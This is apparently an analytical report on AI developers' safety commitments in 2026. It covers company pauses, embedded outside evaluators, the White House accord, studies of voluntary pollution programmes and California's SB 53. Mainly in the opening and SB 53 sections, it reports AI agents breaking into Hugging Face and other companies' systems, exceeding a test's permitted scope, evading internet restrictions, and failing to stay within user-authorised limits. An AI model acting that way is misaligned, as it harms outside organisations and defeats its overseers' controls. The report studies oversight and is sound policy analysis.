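In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. On August 3, the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had exceeded the permitted scope of a test, though this was on a simulated network.

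Both companies then halted some of their work:

- **OpenAI, August.** The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*.
- **Anthropic, August.** In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had stopped outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
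- **OpenAI, September.** On September 20, an agent in training got around internet restrictions and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press added that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.
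- **OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra.** On September 28, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits that its users had authorised.

A company competing with others sacrifices more by pausing the training of its best models than by publishing a document. The August pauses were short, however. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and within three weeks another of its agents had escaped its restrictions.

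The pauses are weaker evidence that companies keep their promises, because most of the pauses did not follow from an earlier promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it still paused some training in August. OpenAI came closer to acting on a written commitment. Its framework requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level, and in early August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Even in this case, outsiders had to rely on the company's own account of what it had stopped and for how long.

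### The promise to embed outside evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer with much the same access as its staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same.

AI developers already used outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described how the company invited experts to test its models, and METR had reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report using unpublished documents and interviews with employees. But the developers controlled these arrangements. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Testers could also lack access at a crucial point. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government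 evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in showed how a short visit limits what investigators can analyze themselves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

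Anthropic has largely kept its pledge with one evaluator, METR. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the company has three levels of access and that METR has the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has the lowest. It is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

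OpenAI followed on November 16 with four pilots, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. A second, broader METR assessment depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.
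- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains. The two intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work and broader access in early 2027.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The contrast between the two companies is clearest in the terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo at OpenAI:

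| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with staff it has not pre-approved |
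| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo has the right to explain publicly how such limits affected its work, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes this right as an essential part of the agreement.

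The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise of employee-level access. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agreed. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised it. In an NPR story reposted in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed to the evaluators' lack of Slack access. Slack messages would show evaluators what employees worry about among themselves.

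OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to staff OpenAI has not approved in advance. The reply is a reasonable defence of starting with a pilot, but it does not explain why Anthropic could offer one evaluator much more a month earlier. Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as negotiations went on.

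### The White House accord of September 2026

Seventeen days after the two chief executives made their pledges, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The accord has four layers, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains in detail:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keeps them from entering outside systems in unintended ways.
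2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

The accord mostly describes what companies "should" do, so it contains few firm promises that could support a deception claim. It also lets each company choose its own auditor and testing method. Signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

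Much of this was already normal practice for some signatories. The leading developers tested their models and published safety assessments before September, and OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024. Only weeks before the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised more than its third layer, which does not require developers to give an outside auditor anything like an employee's access. The accord may even have made it easier for OpenAI to do less. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced its four pilots, it presented them as support for its commitments under the accord. As thezvi noticed, OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

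In remarks quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could accept. If nobody yet knows how best to audit a frontier model, a detailed rule could commit companies to a poor method, while a loose agreement lets them try several. The accord also anticipates that its measures could later become law. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) adds that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If so, the accord could eventually matter in negligence suits.

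Critics see little in the accord that would change a company's behaviour. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance services and would gain from stricter requirements. In terms of the economic models, the accord adds no expected penalty and reduces the threat of legislation if Congress treats it as a substitute for a law. It could reduce the business that a careful developer loses to careless rivals, but only if those rivals sign and comply. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

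Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges be precise, suited to each company's role and publicly verifiable. The accord initially fell short on all three. Its auditors report to the company's board, with no requirement to publish what they find.

The AI accord became more precise on December 3, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and announced dates for several steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder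 to tell whether the auditor sees enough to find a serious problem.

### Whether companies kept the promises that served them

The White House study offers some evidence that companies keep the promises that suit them. All 16 signatories published descriptions of what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since customers want this information. Only five published the results of safety evaluations. All 16 also belonged to a forum for sharing safety information, but they could meet this pledge by joining a government-organised consortium, without sharing anything there.

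Security is an exception to this pattern. Model weights are among a developer's most valuable property, so self-interest should make it protect them well, yet the security commitment had the lowest score. Secrecy probably explains part of the result, because a company may guard its weights closely without describing how. It is harder to explain why half of the signatories showed no evidence of offering rewards for reporting flaws in their AI systems. Such rewards cost a large company little, help it find faults and work better when more people know about them.

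In 2026, the companies did make real sacrifices, but at a time when doing nothing had also become risky. A developer whose agents break into other companies risks losing customers and facing lawsuits, and gives legislators a reason to act. Observers disagree about how voluntary the response was. Thezvi credits OpenAI with bringing in evaluators when nobody was forcing it to, whereas ITPro attributes the decision to political pressure. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and dozens of other incidents in the same week that the company announced its evaluators. The pauses and the new access could therefore reflect sincere concern for safety, a response to the threat of regulation, or both. A better test would be whether companies keep these measures in a year without incidents, when customers and legislators are paying less attention.

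Anthropic's agreement with METR is the measure that most plausibly goes beyond the company's immediate interest. The accord did not require Anthropic to give up its veto over an evaluator's findings, and those findings can cover its practices as well as its models. OpenAI's evaluators have a narrower task. As thezvi points out, none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

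## What voluntary pollution programmes achieved among companies

Nobody can observe what AI companies would have done without their pledges, so it is hard to say how far the pledges changed their behaviour. Economists who study voluntary pollution programmes face the same problem, but they have better data. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report their toxic emissions whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme, so researchers can compare members with non-members.

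### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, the US Congress required factories to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they released or sent elsewhere for disposal. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes these figures, which begin in 1987, as the Toxics Release Inventory. In the 1990s, a plant generally had to report if it had at least ten full-time employees and either made or processed 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year or used more than 10,000 pounds.

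Compulsory reporting matters because companies that report voluntarily can choose what to disclose. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, EPA economists Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016) cite research by Kim and Lyon on a voluntary federal register of greenhouse gases, which found that companies that took part increased their emissions while those that stayed out reduced theirs. No compulsory data of this kind were available for the study of the White House AI commitments.

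The inventory has weaknesses too. Plants often estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and they do not report how much they produce, so a plant can look cleaner just because its sales fell. The chemicals also differ greatly in toxicity, so some researchers weight them accordingly, counting a pound of arsenic for far more than a pound of isopropyl alcohol.

The economist Linda Bui tested whether publishing the figures had itself embarrassed petroleum refineries into polluting less. She linked their reported releases to census data on each plant and compared states with different toxics rules. She concluded that disclosure may have contributed to the fall in reported releases but was not enough to explain it.

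### The 33/50 Program

The EPA started its first voluntary pollution programme, 33/50, in 1991. It chose 17 chemicals from the inventory, including benzene, lead, mercury and several industrial solvents, and set national targets to cut their releases and transfers to 33 percent below the 1988 level by 1992 and 50 percent below it by 1995.

The EPA wrote first to the chief executives of the 600 companies with the highest emissions of these chemicals, and later to about 7,500 others. Roughly 1,300 companies joined. They were only about 16 percent of those invited, but they had produced more than 60 percent of the 1988 emissions, according to *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011). Members did not have to set numerical targets and could leave without penalty. For joining, companies received a certificate, a mention in EPA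 reports and some technical information.

The EPA announced that emissions had halved by 1994, a year early. However, it measured from 1988, so the total included three years of reductions from before the programme existed. Two of the 17 chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, also damage the ozone layer, and the United States was already phasing them out by law under the Montreal Protocol. Companies that had not joined also reduced their emissions.

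Comparing members with non-members does not solve the problem because of selection bias, the error that arises when companies that join a scheme already differ from the others in ways that affect the result. Suppose a company has ordered new equipment that will cut its emissions by 40 percent. It can join without making any further changes and receive a certificate. A rival with old equipment and no plans to replace it stays out. Comparing the two would make the programme appear to have caused a reduction that was going to happen anyway. The bias can also hide a real effect, for instance if companies join because they are struggling to reduce pollution and want advice.

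Vidovic and Khanna's figures show how much the simple comparison depends on which companies or plants a researcher includes:

| Fall in emissions of the 17 chemicals, 1991–1995 | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in the EPA's data | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Publicly traded companies in the main sample | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Plants owned by the member companies in that sample | 46.3% | 42.8% |
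| Larger sample of plants, whoever owned them | 50.9% | 38.6% |

*EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999), the first major study to correct for selection, found that membership led to a statistically significant fall in chemical companies' toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. Khanna and Damon modelled why companies joined, then estimated the programme's effect after allowing for those reasons. Membership also raised companies' expected long-run profitability but lowered their current return on investment, which suggests that members did more than they would have found profitable in the short run. The study's main limitation is that it covers one industry over three years.

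Later studies mostly found smaller effects. In *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2007) studied companies from 19 industry groups that the EPA had invited to join the programme in 1991, and followed them to 1995. They concluded that emissions fell because of a trend independent of the programme. According to Griffiths and colleagues, this is partly because members could count reductions they had made before the programme began.

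Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, studied individual plants and weighted their emissions by toxicity. In most industries, membership in the programme did not lower releases. But she lacked data on which plants had committed to it, and assumed that every plant owned by a member company took part. If many did not, her method would understate the effect on those that did.

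Vidovic and Khanna avoided this problem in their 2011 study by using records of each plant's own commitment. They compared 126 plants that had made a specific commitment with 1,908 that had not, all owned by companies that had joined. To deal with selection, they estimated how likely each plant was to commit, based on factors such as its size and its share of the company's emissions, and used that estimate in place of the plant's actual decision when measuring the effect on emissions.

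One study of a voluntary pollution programme concluded that participation did not reduce emissions, but its estimates are too imprecise to support that conclusion. In its first model, participating plants had emissions about 43 percent lower than otherwise similar plants, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 75 percent lower to 29 percent higher. Only 126 plants had made a commitment, too few to rule out a large effect. In one of the three main models, which allowed for government inspections, the reduction was statistically significant. Vidovic and Khanna also found no significant effect in a larger sample of 8,583 plants, 792 of them participants.

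Other economists still disagree about the programme's effect. Bi and Khanna, also using plant-level records, found that participation significantly reduced emissions. Vidovic and Khanna applied the same method to their own data and found weak evidence that participants had increased their emissions. The effect was probably not large, since such similar data can lead to opposite results, and it was certainly much smaller than the halving of emissions that the EPA announced. A review of several voluntary programmes in the magazine Resources (2007) likewise found no convincing evidence of dramatic improvements.

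There is also some evidence that the 33/50 programme reduced innovation. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study by Carrión-Flores, Innes and Sam, which found that industries with more 33/50 members later produced less new technology, as measured by patent applications. Companies may have met their commitments with quick fixes instead of research.

### Responsible Care before outside certification

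A government agency ran 33/50, but companies can also regulate themselves through a trade association. The best-studied case is Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created in 1989. The industry's reputation was falling, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. An accident at one company's plant could therefore hurt them all, just as an accident at one AI developer could hurt the others.

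The association required all its members to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but not how much companies had to reduce pollution. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could have satisfied by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the late 1990s.

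King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. They analysed toxicity-weighted emissions from 1987 to 1996 at 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. To compare plants fairly, they estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure.

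Members tended to be large and well known, but they polluted more than other companies of the same size and type. They did not catch up once the programme began. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. Both groups were getting cleaner, and the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade.

King and Lenox found no sign that members improved faster than other companies, but they were cautious about concluding that membership slowed companies down. Members again improved more slowly when each company was measured against the rest of its sector, although the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox compared each company with its own earlier record. That comparison removes permanent differences between companies, but it can detect an effect of membership only in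 companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier, and the programme may have encouraged companies outside it to improve by drawing public attention to them.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied a longer period with a stronger method, and their findings were more negative. Their data cover 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care had 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants whose owners did not. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so membership cancelled out between three and four years of progress.

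To correct for selection, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for factors that would make a company more likely to join Responsible Care without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. If a company had several plants, they used characteristics of its other plants. For example, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might give Dow Chemical a reason to join, but should not by itself change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. For the full sample, they used factors such as whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

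The method's main weakness is that its estimate is biased if pressure in one state affects pollution in another, as would happen if Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then introduced it in Louisiana. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In an earlier version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average change in pollution per employee, and found increases of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution in only some of their models. Neither version shows that the programme reduced pollution.

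King and Lenox suggest that a company might pollute more after promising to pollute less because membership can hide its poor performance. Before joining, each company responds to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders can use the differences to identify the worst performers. Once they all display the same logo, a poor performer is harder to tell from a good one and faces less pressure to improve. A similar problem could arise with AI safety frameworks if customers and legislators treat having a framework as proof of good practice without checking what it requires.

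Responsible Care seems to have worked better against accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method on 2,963 plants over the same years and found that members had fewer accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its staff, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If so, the programme helped companies do what was already in their interest. The result depends on the assumption that pressure over pollution affects whether a company joins but not its accident record. That assumption may be wrong if companies that tighten their pollution controls also become safer.

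### What outside certification changed

The association later accepted that self-assessment was not enough. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* describes how it began to introduce outside certification in 2002 and required every member to be certified by an independent auditor from 2005. This removed one weakness, that companies could claim to follow the codes solely on their own word.

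The evidence that certification reduced pollution is weak. When Griffiths and colleagues reviewed the research in 2016, eleven years after certification became compulsory, they still listed Responsible Care among the programmes that showed little sign of additional reductions. They cited King and Lenox, as well as a 2015 paper by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, which found that members improved no more than non-members and may have performed worse.

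A weak effect could arise because auditors certify a company's management system, meaning its policies, training, records and procedures for correcting mistakes. A company can have all of these in good order and still emit as much as before, because the codes let it choose its own targets. The auditors required by Illinois's AI law and by the White House accord could face the same limitation if a developer's framework requires little.

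### When regulators are watching

Voluntary programmes seem to work better on companies that already have regulators' attention. Griffiths and colleagues cite two studies of the 33/50 programme, by Innes and Sam and by Bi and Khanna, which found that previously inspected companies were more likely to join and to reduce their emissions under it. In Strategic Goals, another federal programme, the threat of regulation helped explain reductions by both members and non-members. This fits the economic argument that companies act voluntarily to avoid a law. Comparing members with non-members can therefore miss the threat's effect, because both groups respond to it.

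Griffiths and colleagues found something similar in Ohio. In 2007, the state's environmental agency invited 100 of its largest polluters to join a programme called Tox-Minus. Each participant set its own five-year goal and promised to report its progress every year. Of the 53 plants that joined, 44 had been invited. All 53 supplied information for the first progress report, but only 42 did for the second.

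The researchers matched participants with similar plants that had not joined, and compared changes in air emissions up to 2012. Plants that had received an invitation significantly reduced their emissions whether or not they joined. They may have taken the regulator's letter as a sign that the state was watching and might act if they did nothing. Or the agency may have picked plants whose emissions were unusually high in 2005 and would have fallen anyway. The agency excluded one-time releases from its ranking, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Joining does seem to have reduced emissions of pollutants that the Clean Air Act already regulated, which participants cut by significantly more than non-participants.

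Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when companies keep a promise to police themselves. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under an EPA policy, a company that looks for its own violations, reports them and corrects them can receive a lower penalty. Short and Toffel compared the later conduct of plants that had committed to doing this with that of plants that had not. They used inspections to measure how closely the authorities were watching.

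Plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their word, so the approach worked worst where the public most needed it. The study's main weakness is that regulators do not choose plants to inspect at random, so heavily inspected plants may differ from others in ways that also affect how they behave after making a promise.

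The two findings about regulators are compatible because inspection and threats affect a company at different stages. A company that makes a promise only to escape a specific threat may lose interest once the threat has passed. Regular inspection continues after the promise, so someone is more likely to notice if the company fails to keep it. On this evidence, companies made the AI promises of September 2026 in unfavourable conditions, because they were under strong political pressure and no public authority routinely inspects how American developers carry out the promises.

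### A binding comparison: the EU's candidate list

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, has been in force since 2007 and makes disclosure a legal duty tied to particular dangers. Under REACH, the EU keeps a "candidate list" of substances of very high concern, including chemicals that cause cancer, harm reproduction, or persist in the environment and build up in living things. The list had 15 entries when it was first published in 2008 and about 250 by 2025.

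Adding a substance to the list immediately creates duties for companies, though it does not ban the substance. If an article such as a cable or a toy contains more than 0.1 percent of the substance by weight, the supplier must tell its business customers. It also has 45 days to tell any consumer who asks. Since 2021, suppliers have also had to enter such articles in a public database. The list is called a candidate list because the EU can later move a substance to a second list, after which companies need permission to use it.

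There is some evidence that companies respond by replacing the listed substance. In a 2020 report based largely on a survey of companies, the European Chemicals Agency found that REACH's permission requirements and restrictions were among the main reasons for substitution, along with customer demand. The survey has no comparison group, and companies that had successfully replaced a substance may have been more willing to answer. The survey also cannot separate the effect of disclosure from that of an expected ban. A manufacturer that sees its solvent on the candidate list may replace it because customers object, because it expects to need permission later, or both.

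A binding duty largely removes the selection bias that affected the 33/50 studies, because companies cannot decide whether to join. But regulators choose which substances to list, which can also bias the results. If they tend to list chemicals that already have good alternatives, use of those chemicals would have fallen even without the listing.

Substitution can also leave the public little better off. Bisphenol A, a chemical in the coating of till receipts, joined the candidate list in 2017, and the EU restricted its use in receipts from 2020. Some paper manufacturers switched to bisphenol S, a close chemical relative that the EU did not add to the list until 2023.

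## What changed when AI safety rules became law

California's SB 53 made a common industry practice a legal requirement. Before it passed, the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, presented it as a way to make companies' existing safety commitments enforceable, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. The law has been in force since January 2026, so there is almost a year of evidence on how developers responded. This evidence is weaker than the pollution data because the law applied to every large developer in California from the same day, leaving no comparable group that was exempt.

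### How SB 53 works

A large frontier developer's framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics. The central ones are how it sets capability thresholds and tests for them, what safeguards it applies as a result, and how it reviews the test results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The others include the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to safety incidents, and the risk that a model used in-house gets around human oversight.

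The law lets each developer decide how its safety framework addresses the required topics. For instance, a developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors but doesn't have to hire any. Once the framework is public, however, the developer must follow it. If it promises a test every six months and the developer tests every nine, the developer risks a penalty, even though the law itself doesn't require a test every six months. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that the meaning of "violation" remains legally unclear. Skipping one promised test on three models could count as one violation or three.

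A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval. The law does not define a material change or require the company to list what it altered.

Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they set.

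All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The California Legislature defined such incidents narrowly:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
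- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Under this definition, OpenAI may not have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. No injuries are known, and Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets. The deception category might apply, since the agents evaded the controls that isolated them from the internet. But OpenAI could argue that they broke through those controls without deceiving anyone. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked the state to strengthen the law in August 2026. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another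 organisation's security and expose its confidential information, which closely describes the July break-in at Hugging Face.

The law also protects employees who report problems, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A developer may not punish or silence a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to whoever made the report.

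The rule against false statements is broader than the duty to follow the framework. It forbids misleading claims about compliance with the framework, as well as materially misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them, so it can apply to a blog post, an interview or a voluntary policy. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but that clause provides no fine if they don't.

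### What the EU, New York and Illinois add

The European Union gives its regulator more information. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory sends its framework to the AI Office and supplies each update within five business days. It also reassesses the framework at least every twelve months and keeps a changelog of how and why it changed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were all signatories by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The Code requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which California's law leaves out. Signatories also commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt, so the Code would be more likely to cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

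The Act also gives the European Commission powers that California's Attorney General does not have under SB 53. The Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model.

New York's RAISE Act mainly adds a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a dedicated oversight office. It also requires more detail, which may make a vague framework easier to challenge in New York.

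Illinois adds an annual independent audit, required from January 2028. An earlier version of California's bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would also have made large developers hire an auditor every year, starting in 2030, to assess whether they had substantially followed their own safety protocols. The auditor would have sent a summary to the Attorney General within 30 days. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. Wiener has since predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

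### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. On December 19, it became the first major developer to explain how it would comply, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported. The company already had a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dated from 2023 and had partly inspired the law. It wrote a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, though it could have submitted the existing policy. Anthropic said the older policy would remain voluntary and describe what it considered best practice, even where this went beyond the law or differed from it.

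The two documents overlap, but neither contains everything in the other:

| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Anthropic's framework for SB 53 and other legal duties | Voluntary |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated AI research |
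| Security of model weights | Describes current protections and now holds the promises on security audits | Promises to keep current protections; recommends stronger ones to the whole industry |
| Response to safety incidents | Included | Not among the main commitments |
| Record of changes | Changelog with reasons within 30 days; earlier versions withdrawn | Marked-up comparison for most revisions, but not the largest |

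Several of Anthropic's more distinctive promises are in the voluntary policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund list a public report on overall risk every three to six months, a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures, and a promise to try to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is comparable. The policy also comes with a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. None of these appears in the company's own description of its compliance framework.

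The enforceable document covers a wider range of dangers than the voluntary policy. It includes cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, all of which appear in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. In February 2026, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from the voluntary policy, along with references to cyber operations. If Anthropic had relied on that policy alone, its coverage would now match the law's definition poorly.

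The legal separation may also be less complete than Anthropic intends. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that description too. The Attorney General could argue that a company cannot choose which of two such documents binds it. Even if a court disagreed and Anthropic were free to abandon promises in the voluntary policy, it could still face a penalty under the broader rule on false statements for misleading the public about how well it follows that policy.

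### What OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI did

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company separating its legal and voluntary promises, but it may not be the only one. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks that could still be found, and nine related documents. Zhu reports that commitments moved into Anthropic's compliance framework, and does not describe a similar move at OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI.

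OpenAI made the least visible change. In Zhu's collection, its latest numbered framework is still version 2, from April 2025, five months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The other three companies published new versions around or after the date when the law took effect. Zhu compared each version with the one before and counted the commitments that had changed in substance:

| Developer and revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
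|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, voluntary policy, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, version 2, 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Google's and Meta's revisions added or strengthened far more commitments than they weakened. If these are the frameworks the two companies rely on under SB 53, enforceability has not made them cut back their promises. Anthropic's revision weakened the most commitments, in a document the company had just declared voluntary. But xAI's revision also weakened more commitments than it strengthened. The counts also weight trivial and important promises equally.

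xAI also published no account of its changes. SB 53 requires a justification for any material modification, so this looks like a possible violation if xAI is a large frontier developer and its June revision was material in the legal sense. Zhu does not accuse the company of breaking the law, and the study's definition of a material change applies to single commitments, whereas the statute refers to the framework as a whole. With 44 changed commitments, though, it would be hard to argue that the framework as a whole was much the same.

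### A legal floor or weaker promises

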